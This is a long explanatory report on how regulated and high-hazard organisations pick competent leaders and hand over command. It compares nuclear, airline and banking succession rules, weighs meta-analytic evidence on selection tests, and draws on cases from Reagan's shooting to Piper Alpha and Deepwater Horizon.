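The airline chooses who fills the required posts and records their names and duties in its manual. It can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to accept someone whose experience is different but comparable. The FAA can also approve fewer posts, or different ones, if the airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety.

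A fixed list of requirements makes some kinds of succession planning easier. An airline knows which certificate its next chief pilot will need, so it can check every possible successor today. If the only deputy lacks the certificate, the airline finds out before the chief pilot leaves. A British nuclear company has to work out the equivalent requirements itself.

Certificates and years of experience are only a rough guide to how well somebody will manage. An excellent captain may be bad at running a department of 2,000 pilots. The list may also miss a post that has become important at one airline, such as the head of the team that maintains its flight-planning software. The nuclear approach could catch that post if the company draws up its baseline honestly and thoroughly.

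Because a qualified person must serve full-time, an airline cannot easily share a vacant post among its other managers for long. If it breaks the rules, the FAA can seek a fine, or suspend or revoke the certificate that allows it to fly. Grounding an airline over one vacancy would be drastic, so the threat is probably most useful for getting the airline to fill the post quickly.

### Banks in Britain

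After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament decided that it had been too hard to hold individual bankers responsible for failures. It responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises their behaviour.

The regulators designate certain jobs as senior management functions, including the chief executive, the finance director, the chief risk officer, the head of internal audit and the chair of the board. A bank needs a regulator's approval before somebody takes up one of these jobs. This is the main difference from the nuclear system, in which ONR examines how the company makes appointments but does not approve each new manager.

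The person has to pass a *fit-and-proper test*, which checks competence, honesty and financial soundness. The bank assesses the person first and should apply to the regulator only if it is satisfied. The regulator then makes its own assessment. The bank must also reassess the person's fitness for the job at least once a year.

Each application includes a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. The bank also keeps a map showing how all its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. When somebody leaves, the map helps the board see which duties are no longer assigned to anyone. Without the map, two executives might each assume that the other had taken over responsibility for, say, the bank's computer systems.

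The regime also requires a bank to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need. Suppose a chief risk officer discovers a flaw in the bank's mortgage model and leaves three weeks later after a quarrel. If nobody else knows about the flaw, her successor may approve another year of bad loans. A good handover note would list the flaw, the people working on it and the date of the next decision. The note is easiest to produce if managers keep it up to date while they are still in the job, because someone who has just been dismissed may be unwilling to write one.

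The *12-week rule* covers sudden departures. As it stood in early 2025, it let an unapproved person cover for a senior manager for up to 12 weeks if the absence was temporary or reasonably unforeseen. At that time the law gave the regulators three months to decide on a complete application, about a week longer than the cover could last. They could decide sooner, but even a bank that applied on the first day of a vacancy had no guarantee of an answer before its cover ran out. It needed a good stand-in and a fairly clear idea of the permanent successor, or at least an interim one for whom it could seek approval straight away.

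Under the regime, regulators can fine somebody who knowingly does a senior manager's job without approval, and they can fine or ban a senior manager for misconduct. A separate offence, created in 2013, allows a court to imprison a senior manager for up to seven years for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors would have to prove a good deal for a conviction, including that the decision caused the failure.

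US bank regulators have explicitly asked for succession planning. In 2014 guidelines for the largest national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called on the board, or one of its committees, to approve a written programme for developing, recruiting and replacing senior people, including the chief executive and the heads of risk management and internal audit. This went further than the New York Stock Exchange's rule because a supervisor could ask to see the programme and criticise it.

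### Delay, cost and box-ticking

Critics of these controls complain that approval is slow and expensive, and that companies produce paperwork for the regulator's benefit. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum provides some evidence for this in its own guide, where it calls for "minimum bureaucracy" in handling small changes and notes that sending them all to a committee would use a lot of resources. It also argues that compliance systems added afterwards encourage a poor safety culture, in which people care about appearing to comply.

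The Forum reports that companies still carry out many of their assessments retrospectively because senior managers do not follow the process. An assessment made after a reorganisation can identify damage but not prevent it. The Forum blames a lack of understanding and recommends training. Impatience, which training would do less to address, may also be a cause, since the guide says that senior managers often want changes made quickly and sometimes set unrealistic deadlines.

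ONR replies that a baseline should not be a significant extra burden, because any organisation needs to know what people and skills it requires. This is a fair point about the baseline, but it is less convincing for the surrounding system of categories, registers, independent checks and reviews, which a well-run company might not create on the same scale if it weren't required to.

ONR does limit the burden on companies. It does not expect a detailed analysis of every task, and it prefers companies to monitor signs of strain such as maintenance backlogs and excessive hours. Low-hazard sites can use a simpler process for managing change. If a company shows that its arrangements for organisational change are consistent with the industry's guide, inspectors should accept them as sufficient. The like-for-like rule exempts many ordinary appointments from the change process.

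ONR tells inspectors to confirm that the people in each post can realistically do the work to the required standard, not just that every post is filled, and to talk to the workforce as well as the board. Whether this succeeds will depend on the inspector. Someone who spends a day with the shift crews may learn that a deputy has never run a start-up, which may not be clear from the register.

Delay can be dangerous when a post is empty. The Forum notes that slow changes add to stress and workload, and waiting for the perfect candidate does not make a bank with no chief risk officer safer. Appointing temporary cover quickly and checking the permanent appointee more slowly is therefore a reasonable compromise. The nuclear and banking rules both allow something like this, but they limit the stand-in differently. A nuclear company can restrict the duties of somebody who is not fully competent,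 while the 12-week rule in banking limits how long the stand-in can serve. Restricting duties seems more important at a hazardous plant, because an unqualified person can approve a bad modification on the first day.

### The rules compared

| | British nuclear site | Large US airline | British bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which posts are covered? | Any post that can affect nuclear safety, as identified by the company, including directors | Five named management posts, which do not include the chief executive | Designated senior jobs, including the chief executive and the chair |
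| What qualifies somebody? | Competence requirements set by the company for each role | Certificates and experience set by regulation for four posts, and a general requirement for the director of safety | The fit-and-proper test |
| Who approves the person? | The company, though ONR can declare a duly authorised person unfit | The airline, though the FAA must agree to exceptions | The bank first, then a regulator |
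| What happens if the post is vacant? | Risk assessment for absences of more than four weeks, and temporary cover with a defined end | The airline still needs a qualified person serving full-time | Up to 12 weeks of cover without approval, as the rule stood in early 2025 |
| What can the regulator do? | Halt an organisational change, or have a duly authorised person removed from the role | Seek a fine, or suspend or revoke the airline's certificate | Refuse approval, or fine or ban the individual |

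## How is the competence to lead assessed, and how well do the tests predict?

Regulators can require a company to appoint competent people, but someone has to judge whether each candidate is competent. Psychologists have decades of data on how well the usual assessment methods predict performance in ordinary jobs. They have far less on how well those methods predict the performance of chief executives, and almost none on how well they predict a manager's behaviour in an emergency such as an oil platform fire.

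### The main methods

In a *structured interview*, the interviewers ask every candidate the same questions, drawn from an analysis of the job, and score the answers against a written scale. A typical question begins "tell me about a time when". An unstructured interview is more like a conversation, and each candidate may get different questions.

*Cognitive tests* measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. An *assessment centre* is a set of exercises lasting about a day. A candidate might chair a meeting, work through a full inbox and deal with an actor playing an angry manager, while several assessors take notes. A *reference check* collects accounts of the candidate's behaviour from people who have worked with them. In a *simulated emergency*, the candidate takes command in a mock control room while instructors feed in alarms, equipment failures and bad news.

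*Predictive validity* is the correlation between candidates' scores on an assessment and their later performance in the job. A correlation of 0 means the assessment is no better than drawing lots, and 1 means it ranks everybody perfectly. Most researchers use supervisors' ratings to measure performance. Supervisors disagree, so researchers usually adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be without that noise in the ratings.

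### How the ranking changed

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a ranking of selection methods by their correlation with job performance, which became the standard reference. Work samples, in which the candidate does part of the job, ranked highest at 0.54. Structured interviews and cognitive tests were both at 0.51.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed the existing evidence and added newer studies. Most of the validity estimates fell. The estimate for structured interviews fell to 0.42, still the highest of any method, and the estimate for cognitive tests fell to 0.31.

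A correlation of 0.42 is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a chance. Suppose that scores and performance are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line with even scatter. If their correlation is r, the share of candidates who are in the top half on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Half of all candidates are in the top half on the test, so dividing by one half gives the chance that one of those people is also in the top half on performance:

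0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

If interview scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.42, a candidate who scores in the top half has about a 64% chance of performing in the top half. If a company interviews 100 people, about 32 of the 50 with the best scores would perform in the top half, compared with about 25 of 50 chosen at random.

The same formula gives the chance that the better scorer of two randomly chosen candidates will also be the better performer. In the invented chemical company, the technical director and the head of sales both want to be chief executive. If the technical director scores higher in a structured interview, there is about a 64% chance that the technical director would also be the better chief executive, or somewhat more if the gap in scores is wide. That makes the interview well worth holding, but the higher scorer would still be the wrong choice more than a third of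 the time.

The table gives the old and new estimates for several methods, with the chance worked out from the latest figure.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues' reanalysis | Later update | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | | 61% |
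| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | | 52% |

Schmidt and Hunter put reference checks at 0.26, or about 58%.

Regulators who require a minimum number of years in a job may still be right to do so, despite the low figure for experience. The studies compare people whom an employer might plausibly have hired, so they don't test whether a novice could do a job such as captaining an airliner. But once two candidates have both met the minimum, an extra ten years of experience should count for little.

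Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, observe that the methods now ranked near the top for predicting job performance are specific to the job. A company tends to learn more by asking candidates to do or describe the actual work than by measuring general traits such as intelligence or conscientiousness. For a hazardous plant, this favours asking candidates about plant start-ups and maintenance backlogs over giving them an off-the-shelf leadership questionnaire.

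All of these figures are averages, and validity varies a lot between employers. For structured interviews, the standard deviation across settings is 0.19, and validity would fall below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Job knowledge tests have a slightly lower average validity but vary less, so the same share of settings would fall below 0.23. A board that will never find out how well its own interviews predict performance might reasonably add a job knowledge test in case they predict poorly.

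Combining methods also offsets much of the fall in the validity estimates. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common measures, including structured interviews and cognitive tests. The average was 0.47 with the new figures, compared with 0.51 with the old ones.

### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the fall in the estimate for cognitive tests comes from a change in how researchers correct for *range restriction*. If a company hires only the applicants who do best on a test, everyone it can study afterwards has a high score. Small differences between high scores explain little of the variation in performance, so the test seems to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants.

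Researchers can correct for the narrower spread of scores among people hired by comparing it with the spread among applicants. If a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread among its recruits is about 60% of that among all applicants, and the correction raises the test's estimated validity by up to two thirds.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object that earlier researchers took a large correction that suited a minority of studies and applied it to all of them. In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested current employees whom the company had hired by some other method. If a company hired its accountants through interviews and first gave them a reasoning test five years later, that test played no part in selecting them, so their scores should be nearly as spread out as the applicants' would have been. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the employees'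 spread would usually be at least 90% of the applicants', unless the old method closely resembled the new test or the company hired fewer than one applicant in ten.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed this reasoning, as did several other psychologists. Some of them pointed out that older studies had found similar validity for applicants and existing employees. If the company's filtering had made range restriction much worse among applicants, validity should have looked lower for them. Others noted that being unable to measure the restriction does not show that it is absent.

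*A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, answers the first objection by saying that the critics had mixed two kinds of applicant study. In some, the company used the test to choose whom to hire, and in others it gave the test but ignored the scores. A 1984 review that the critics had cited separated the two. Cognitive tests had an observed validity of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants when the company ignored the scores, and 0.26 when it used them. One would expect this pattern if range restriction is worst where the company hires on the test.

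On the second objection, Sackett and colleagues agree that researchers should make the correction when they have the information to do so. When researchers lack that information, Sackett and colleagues would rather accept a small underestimate than risk a large overestimate.

The old figure of 0.51 for cognitive tests relied on Hunter's analysis of a US government test battery. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he estimated their spread by pooling employees from many different jobs. His estimate was about 50% wider than the spread within a typical job. Sackett and colleagues repeated the method with newer data on about 38,000 people, but shrank the pooled spread by 10% because applicants for one job are more alike than the whole workforce. Their estimate was only 6% wider than the spread within a typical job. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction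 Estimates*, also conclude that using national norms instead of recent local applicants leads to overestimates.

More recent data suggest that 0.51 is too high whichever side is right about the correction. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) gathered 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an observed validity for cognitive ability of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Applying Hunter's 50% correction to all of these samples, on top of the usual allowance for noisy ratings, would give only about 0.30. Critics had worried that an early version of this work relied on studies designed to promote rival tests. In a check they called preliminary, the researchers found no difference between those studies and the rest.

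The dispute matters less for interviews. If the old estimate were right, the chance in the worked example would rise from 64% to 67%. Either way, a board should hold structured interviews but not trust them too much.

Nearly all these figures depend on supervisors' ratings of overall performance, which is a bigger problem for safety. Sackett and colleagues accept that such ratings may leave out important parts of a job. A shift manager's boss sees hundreds of routine shifts and perhaps no serious emergency, so a good rating mostly reflects routine work. Chief executives have no ordinary supervisor to rate them.

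### Studies of chief executives

*Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) uses unusually detailed data on 316 candidates for chief executive at companies that private equity investors owned or were considering buying. The consulting firm ghSMART assessed the candidates between 2000 and 2006. Each had a structured interview of about four hours, which started with childhood and covered every job since. The interviewer then wrote a report of 20 to 40 pages and graded the candidate on 30 characteristics, such as persistence, listening skills and attention to detail.

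The grades tended to vary along two dimensions. The first was general ability, since people who scored well on one characteristic often scored well on the others. The second ranged from interpersonal skills, such as teamwork and openness to criticism, to execution skills, such as speed and persistence.

Companies hired or kept 224 of the candidates. Kaplan and colleagues asked the investors how these people had done and got answers for 81, of whom 37 had succeeded, 30 had failed and 14 had mixed results. They also used public information, such as whether the company later went bankrupt or sold for a good price. In buyouts of established companies, the successful chief executives had more general ability and stronger execution skills. They were efficient, organised, persistent and aggressive, and they held people to account. The pattern was weaker in start-ups backed by venture capital, where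 teamwork was associated with slightly worse results.

Kaplan and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out matching, in which certain kinds of people end up at certain kinds of company. If investors send their most aggressive managers to the companies with the best prospects, those managers will look effective whatever they do. The sample of 81 is also small for a study of 30 characteristics, and the investors who judged success had already read the assessments, which may have influenced their judgement. Fewer than half of the 81 were clear successes despite the extensive interviews, although the investors might have done worse without them.

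Success here meant success for investors over a few years, and none of the measures included accidents. ghSMART's guidelines define the characteristic "fast" as taking action quickly without getting bogged down by obstacles. That is useful when turning round a chain of shops, but it can be dangerous at a hazardous plant. At Flixborough, the staff treated a cracked reactor as an obstacle and quickly bypassed it. A board at a hazardous company should not assume that the profile that suits buyout investors is also safe.

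In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) extended the work to 2,603 assessments, including those of candidates for other senior posts and at publicly traded companies. Four factors accounted for more than half of the variation in the grades. The first was general ability, and the other three contrasted execution with interpersonal skills, charisma with analytical skills, and strategic thinking with attention to managerial detail. Candidates for chief executive scored higher than others on ability, execution, charisma and strategy. Candidates for finance chief had nearly the opposite profile, with stronger analytical skills and more attention to detail.

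This is another reason for a board not to treat a finance chief who steps in during an emergency as the natural permanent successor.

In their 2017 working paper, Kaplan and Sorensen also followed candidates for other posts to see who later became a chief executive somewhere. Those with more ability, execution skill, charisma and strategic vision were more likely to do so. This is evidence that the interviews measure something lasting, since most of the later employers had never seen the reports, but it doesn't show whether those candidates did the job well. Women scored about the same as men on the four factors but were less likely to become chief executives, so the companies were also choosing on other grounds.

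Candidates with better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired, but in the earlier study success was associated with execution. Newswise's *What are the four characteristics that predict a CEO*, a summary of the working paper, presents this as evidence that boards often give interpersonal skills too much weight. That seems plausible, since a likeable candidate has an obvious advantage in an interview. But the link with performance depends on the small 2012 sample, and a chief executive who listens badly may be particularly dangerous at a plant where engineers need to report bad news.

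### Examining reactor operators

At nuclear plants, assessors can watch people do the critical part of the job because a simulator can reproduce the control room. Part 55 of the US nuclear regulations requires this kind of assessment. Anyone who operates the controls of a power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), except supervised trainees, and anyone who directs the operators needs a senior licence. The details below describe the rules as of 2025.

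An applicant takes a written examination on subjects such as reactor physics, the plant's design and its emergency procedures. Applicants for the senior licence answer additional questions, including some on how to assess the plant's state and pick the right procedure. The plant's owner may write the examination, but the NRC must approve it.

The operating test has two parts. In one, the applicant walks through the plant with an examiner and explains how to do particular tasks. In the other, a crew works in the simulator while the examiners introduce faults, such as a stuck valve followed by a leak. The examiners assess whether the applicant notices what is happening, follows the procedures and works well with the crew. An applicant for the senior licence must also direct the crew.

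After passing, operators must go through a requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The licence lasts six years. To keep it active, the holder must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again.

These rules make operators' competence unusually easy to check, but they also limit who can step in. The licence covers a particular plant, so even an excellent shift supervisor from another site cannot take over immediately. A manager who left the control room for head office three years ago may still know the reactor well, but can't lawfully relieve the supervisor until they complete the required hours.

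In Britain, where the companies conduct the examinations, ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) calls on them to assess decision-making, communication and leadership as well as technical knowledge, and to train people with emergency duties to cope with stress. This makes assessors harder to choose, because a panel of excellent engineers may not know how to judge whether a commander is calm or only confident.

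Under ONR's rule for deputies, someone covering for sickness or holidays need not have every skill the permanent holder has, but the company should identify the main safety tasks in the job and make sure the deputy can do them. Deputies may also need more frequent practice because they rarely do the work.

### Testing offshore commanders

An offshore installation manager runs an oil or gas platform and takes command in an emergency, when help from shore may be hours away. After the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which the platform's command broke down, the public inquiry recommended that operators select these managers partly for their ability to command and give them regular practice in making emergency decisions.

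The industry's training body, OPITO, produced a standard for assessing managers in simulated emergencies. The candidate sits in a room fitted out as an emergency control centre, with a small team. Other people play the fire crew, the radio operator or the coastguard, and phone in reports that may be late, incomplete or contradictory. Assessors judge whether the candidate:

- assesses the situation and takes effective action
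- keeps up communications
- delegates
- manages the team
- copes with stress, both their own and other people's

With a list of this kind, assessors have to look at behaviour they would probably miss in an interview. For example, a manager might describe the evacuation procedure perfectly but then spend the first ten minutes of the exercise on the telephone to head office.

The psychologist Rhona Flin and her colleagues studied these managers in the years after the disaster. In *Personality and emergency command ability* (1996), Flin and Georgina Slaven compared managers' answers to personality questionnaires with assessors' ratings of their command in simulated emergencies, and found only a few weak links. Questionnaires do not seem to be a good way to find a "born commander", if such a person exists, and companies cannot use them to avoid the expense of simulated emergencies.

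Flin's book *Sitting in the Hot Seat* (1996) draws on research into how experienced commanders make decisions under time pressure. They often recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and take the first action that seems workable, without comparing options. If that is right, a good test needs scenarios the candidate has not rehearsed. A candidate who has practised the same gas leak four times may recognise it instantly but not know what to do if the power also fails.

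### Do these tests predict conduct in real emergencies?

There is very little direct evidence that the tests predict how well people lead in real emergencies. To find out, researchers would need the test scores of people who later commanded real emergencies and a fair rating of how each of them did. Serious emergencies are rare, and a study would need about 85 commanders to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Emergencies also differ so much that a commander who lost three people in an explosion may have done better than one who lost nobody in a small fire.

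Range restriction makes it even harder to tell how well simulator tests predict performance. Anyone who fails the test should never get the job, so nobody finds out how they would have performed. Those who pass have often been recorded only as passes, which leaves no scores to compare. Even if thoroughly tested managers did handle emergencies better, the reason might be the practice they got in the simulator. That would be good for safety, but it would not show that the test can identify the right person beforehand.

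The case for simulators therefore depends mostly on their resemblance to the job. An operator who cannot follow the procedure for a leak in a simulator is unlikely to manage it in the plant, so a failure is fairly convincing evidence. A pass is weaker evidence, because the candidate knew that a fault was coming and that nobody could die. Work samples in ordinary jobs have a validity of about 0.33, which is useful but modest, and it would be optimistic to assume that performance in a simulated disaster predicts performance in a real one much better.

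If nuclear companies kept numerical scores from the annual simulator tests, researchers could check whether the crews with the best scores also handled unplanned shutdowns best. These shutdowns are far more common than accidents, and the plant's instruments record what the crew did and when.

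## Who takes command when a leader is suddenly gone?

Even a commander who has passed every test cannot lead while unconscious, out of contact or frozen with fear. Someone else then has to take over within minutes or hours, and everyone has to know who that is. The US federal government has detailed written rules for this. Two offshore disasters show that command can also fail when the leader is alive and still formally in charge.

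### Continuity planning in the US government

Continuity planning prepares an organisation to keep its most important work going through a disaster. FEMA's 2024 directive applies to the whole executive branch, including the intelligence agencies and the Postal Service. Each agency lists its essential functions and makes a senior official accountable for each one, so the planning covers the work as well as the person at the top.

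The order of succession must set out what triggers a handover and how the agency will tell people about it. The agency must keep copies of the order and the delegations of authority at every site it might move to, in case the copies at its usual site are destroyed. It must also give officials written notice of who might take over their authority.

The federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 restricts who may temporarily fill most posts that need the Senate's approval, and for how long. The limit is generally 210 days, with extensions while the Senate considers a nominee. Like the British nuclear rule on temporary cover, the law is meant to stop an acting appointment from quietly becoming permanent.

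If headquarters is unusable, the agency can send an emergency team to an alternate site. FEMA's model letter of appointment warns team members that they may have to stay there for 30 days. The agency can also use *devolution*, which means handing both the authority and the work to staff already at a distant site. Devolution is the better option when the people at headquarters are dead, trapped or unreachable. FEMA's 2023 planning framework no longer relies on staff getting enough warning to relocate, which strengthens the case for having trained people elsewhere from the start.

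Suppose an explosion cuts off the Washington headquarters of an agency that warns towns when a dam is about to fail. The head of the Denver office is third in the order of succession and must take over if she can't reach the director or his deputy within 30 minutes. Her duty officer tries the landline, then a mobile, a satellite phone and finally the radio, following the kind of ranked list that FEMA wants agencies to prepare. Nobody answers, so she takes command and her staff issue the warnings.

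At noon the director gets out of the building with a working phone and starts giving orders. If the delegation keeps Denver in charge until the director formally takes his powers back, there is still only one leader. Otherwise the dam operators may get orders from both. The 30-minute limit can also cause a false alarm, because the director may be well but have a dead phone line. The agency can reduce the damage from a false alarm by letting Denver issue warnings but not, for example, dismiss staff or rewrite the budget.

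An agency finds out whether its plan works by practising it. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive 1*, the 2017 rules that the present directive replaced, already required tests, training and exercises. The current rules call for a roster of trained people, with alternates, who have accepted their emergency roles in writing. A drill can reveal that a successor's password has expired or that nobody in Denver knows how to use the radio. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) gives similar advice to organisations outside the federal government, so a company could borrow much of the system.

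None of this guarantees that people will be told when a leader is unavailable. On 1 January 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin went into hospital with complications from surgery. The next day his staff transferred some of his powers to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, who was on holiday in Puerto Rico, without telling her that he was in hospital. The transfer allowed Hicks to act lawfully, but she and the White House didn't find out he was in hospital until 4 January.

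### Handing over the presidency

Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, the vice president becomes president if the president dies, resigns or is removed. Two other sections deal with a president who may return to duty.

Under Section 3 of the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the president writes to the leaders of both houses of Congress saying that he cannot carry out his duties. The vice president then becomes acting president until the president sends a second letter saying that he can. If the president can't or won't write the first letter, Section 4 lets the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet make the declaration instead.

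On 30 March 1981, at 2:27 p.m., a gunman shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan was under general anaesthetic that afternoon while surgeons operated on him. Vice President George Bush was in Texas and flew back on a plane that had no secure voice link to Washington. Senior officials gathered in the White House Situation Room.

At about 4:15 p.m. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters, "I am in control here, in the White House", pending the vice president's return. He also misstated the constitutional order by putting himself directly after the vice president, when the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate both came before him. His defenders say he meant only that he was running things in the building. But he also told reporters that no alert measures were necessary, although Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had already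 raised the readiness of some bomber crews. Bush reached the White House at about 7 p.m., four and a half hours after the shooting.

Nobody invoked the amendment that day, so for several hours Reagan legally held the powers of the presidency but was unable to use them. He was in no state to sign a letter, which left only Section 4. The White House counsel, Fred Fielding, had papers ready for a transfer, but an aide, Richard Darman, locked them in his safe to prevent a discussion in the Situation Room.

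By contrast, President Biden transferred his powers to Vice President Kamala Harris at 10:10 a.m. on 19 November 2021, before he was anaesthetised for a colonoscopy, and took them back at 11:35. Harris was acting president for 85 minutes, and it was always clear who was in charge.

The comparison is a little unfair, since Biden knew the date in advance and Reagan didn't, but it shows how much a planned handover depends on things that could also be ready for an emergency, such as an agreed text, known recipients and a reachable deputy. Routine use may help too, since a leader who has handed over for a minor procedure will presumably find it less humiliating to do so for a serious one. When Reagan had bowel surgery in 1985, he transferred his powers for almost eight hours but wrote that he didn't think the amendment was meant for such brief incapacity. George W. Bush used Section 3 openly for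 colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007.

### Piper Alpha: a commander who gave no orders

On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed one of its safety valves. Flammable vapour escaped and exploded. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises Lord Cullen's public inquiry, reports that 165 of the 226 people on board died, along with two rescuers.

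The platform had a leader, the offshore installation manager. Marcella and Lockerbie's *The information environment and information behaviour of the Offshore Installation Manager (OIM)* traces the post to the 1965 collapse of the Sea Gem rig, which killed 13 people. The inquiry called for someone on each installation with authority like a ship's captain's. A 1971 law required companies to appoint such a manager, but at first there were no guidelines on competence. Companies mostly chose former naval or merchant officers.

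Many of Piper Alpha's crew gathered in the accommodation block, as they had been trained to, and waited for an evacuation. Smoke began to fill the block. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, 81 people died there waiting for instructions. Survivors got to the water on their own initiative, some by jumping from a great height.

Cullen concluded that the manager must soon have realised that the fire had defeated the platform's safety systems, yet he "took no initiative in an attempt to save life". Telling people to leave the accommodation block by any available route would have been dangerous, but less dangerous than staying. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that such an order might have significantly reduced deaths in the block (Hansard, 1990).

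The manager of Piper Alpha died in the disaster, so he could not explain why he never gave the order to evacuate. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, suspects that his panic came partly from knowing that the passageways were blocked and the lifeboats out of reach. If she is right, the platform's layout was part of the reason he failed to lead. A calmer person might have saved more of the crew, but would have had few good options.

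Command failed on the neighbouring platforms as well. Oil from the pipelines connecting them to Piper Alpha fed the fire. The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications. The other managers knew something was wrong but assumed somebody would tell them to shut down if necessary, so they took 30 to 60 minutes to do so. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that the crews of two of the platforms, Tartan and Claymore, could see the fire but did not feel they had the power to stop production without an instruction from shore.

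The platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha could have stopped the flow of oil at once, but they were waiting for an order from people who could no longer send one. An earlier shutdown would not have removed all the danger, because the gas pipelines, whose rupture destroyed Piper Alpha, held so much gas that emptying them would have taken days.

Managers had neither trained nor practised for an emergency on another company's platform. On Piper Alpha itself, the crew held only 13 evacuation drills in one six-month period, when they should have held one every week, and they had not held a full-scale shutdown drill for three years.

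Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them. The main one was that every operator should submit a safety case to a single regulator, covering its management of safety, its major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of escape. He also wrote that the manager's post needed more command ability than ordinary management jobs, which led to the simulator tests described in the previous section. Oil & Gas UK's *Industry Guidelines for the Management of Competence and Training in Emergency Response* (2010) later treated the manager's emergency deputy as a separate role.

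### Deepwater Horizon: two people in charge

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The contractor Transocean owned it and was drilling a well for BP. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

The rig could move under its own power, so it counted as a ship and had a master. It also had an installation manager, who ran the drilling and was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The master was in charge when the rig was travelling or in an emergency.

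This division required command to change hands during an emergency. The US Coast Guard's investigation, published in 2011, found that authority did not pass immediately to the master when the explosions began. The crew needed to use the emergency disconnect, which is designed to seal the well and release the rig from it, cutting off the fire's fuel. The master should have been in command by then, but he asked the installation manager for permission. A crew member pressed the button about seven minutes after the first explosion.

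The rig did not disconnect, probably because the explosions had already damaged the equipment. If so, an earlier order might have made no difference unless it came almost at once. In that case, the confusion over command is better evidence that the arrangement was weak than that it led to the deaths.

The Coast Guard traced the arrangement partly to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, which had registered the rig in a category that allowed two leaders. The Coast Guard recommended that every such rig working in US waters have a clearly designated person in charge, in normal operations and in emergencies.

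A separate commission appointed by President Obama focused more on why the well blew out. Marcella and Lockerbie quote its conclusion that most of the failures could be "traced back to underlying failures of management and communication", within and between the companies. People had made critical decisions without realising they were critical. A clear chain of command would not have solved this, because a commander can't overrule a bad decision that nobody has recognised as important.

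Four managers with detailed knowledge of drilling had visited the rig that day to promote safety, but they paid little attention to the hazardous work around them. Although they outranked the crew, running the well was not their job.

### What the better arrangements have in common

In both the good cases and the proposed fixes, exactly one person is in command at any moment and the handover is explicit. Biden's letters transferred presidential power this way. On a drilling rig, a loudspeaker announcement such as "the master has command" would be enough if the crew have practised it and the log records the time. Putting the emergency commander in charge all along is safer still, because it avoids a handover at the start of an emergency.

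Where the deputy should be depends on the job. FEMA's preference for a distant successor makes sense for work that people can do by telephone. The deputy commander of an oil platform has to be on the platform, ideally in or near the control room, to see what the commander sees. A company that does hazardous work may need one deputy on site who can act in the first minute and another elsewhere in case the site is lost.

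Some actions should follow a fixed rule rather than wait for a commander's decision. If platforms had been required to stop sending oil when they lost contact with a burning neighbour, the managers of Tartan and Claymore would not have had to make a decision they did not feel free to make. Such a rule will sometimes shut a platform down because of a broken radio. This is usually worth it if the platform loses only an hour's production, though after each false alarm companies will be tempted to lengthen the delay before shutdown.

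Limits on a successor's powers make people more willing to trigger a handover, because a mistaken one does less harm. But limits that are too strict can leave the successor unable to deal with the emergency. On Piper Alpha, a deputy who could call the coastguard but not order an evacuation could have done little for the men in the accommodation block.

### Who decides that a leader can no longer lead?

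The hardest case is a leader who is ill but has not resigned and still has power over the people who would have to say that the leader is ill.

President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and remained in office until March 1921. His wife and his doctor concealed how ill he was. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, called Cabinet meetings in Wilson's absence, and in February 1920 Wilson made him resign over it. Lansing's removal gave his colleagues a reason not to raise the subject of Wilson's illness.

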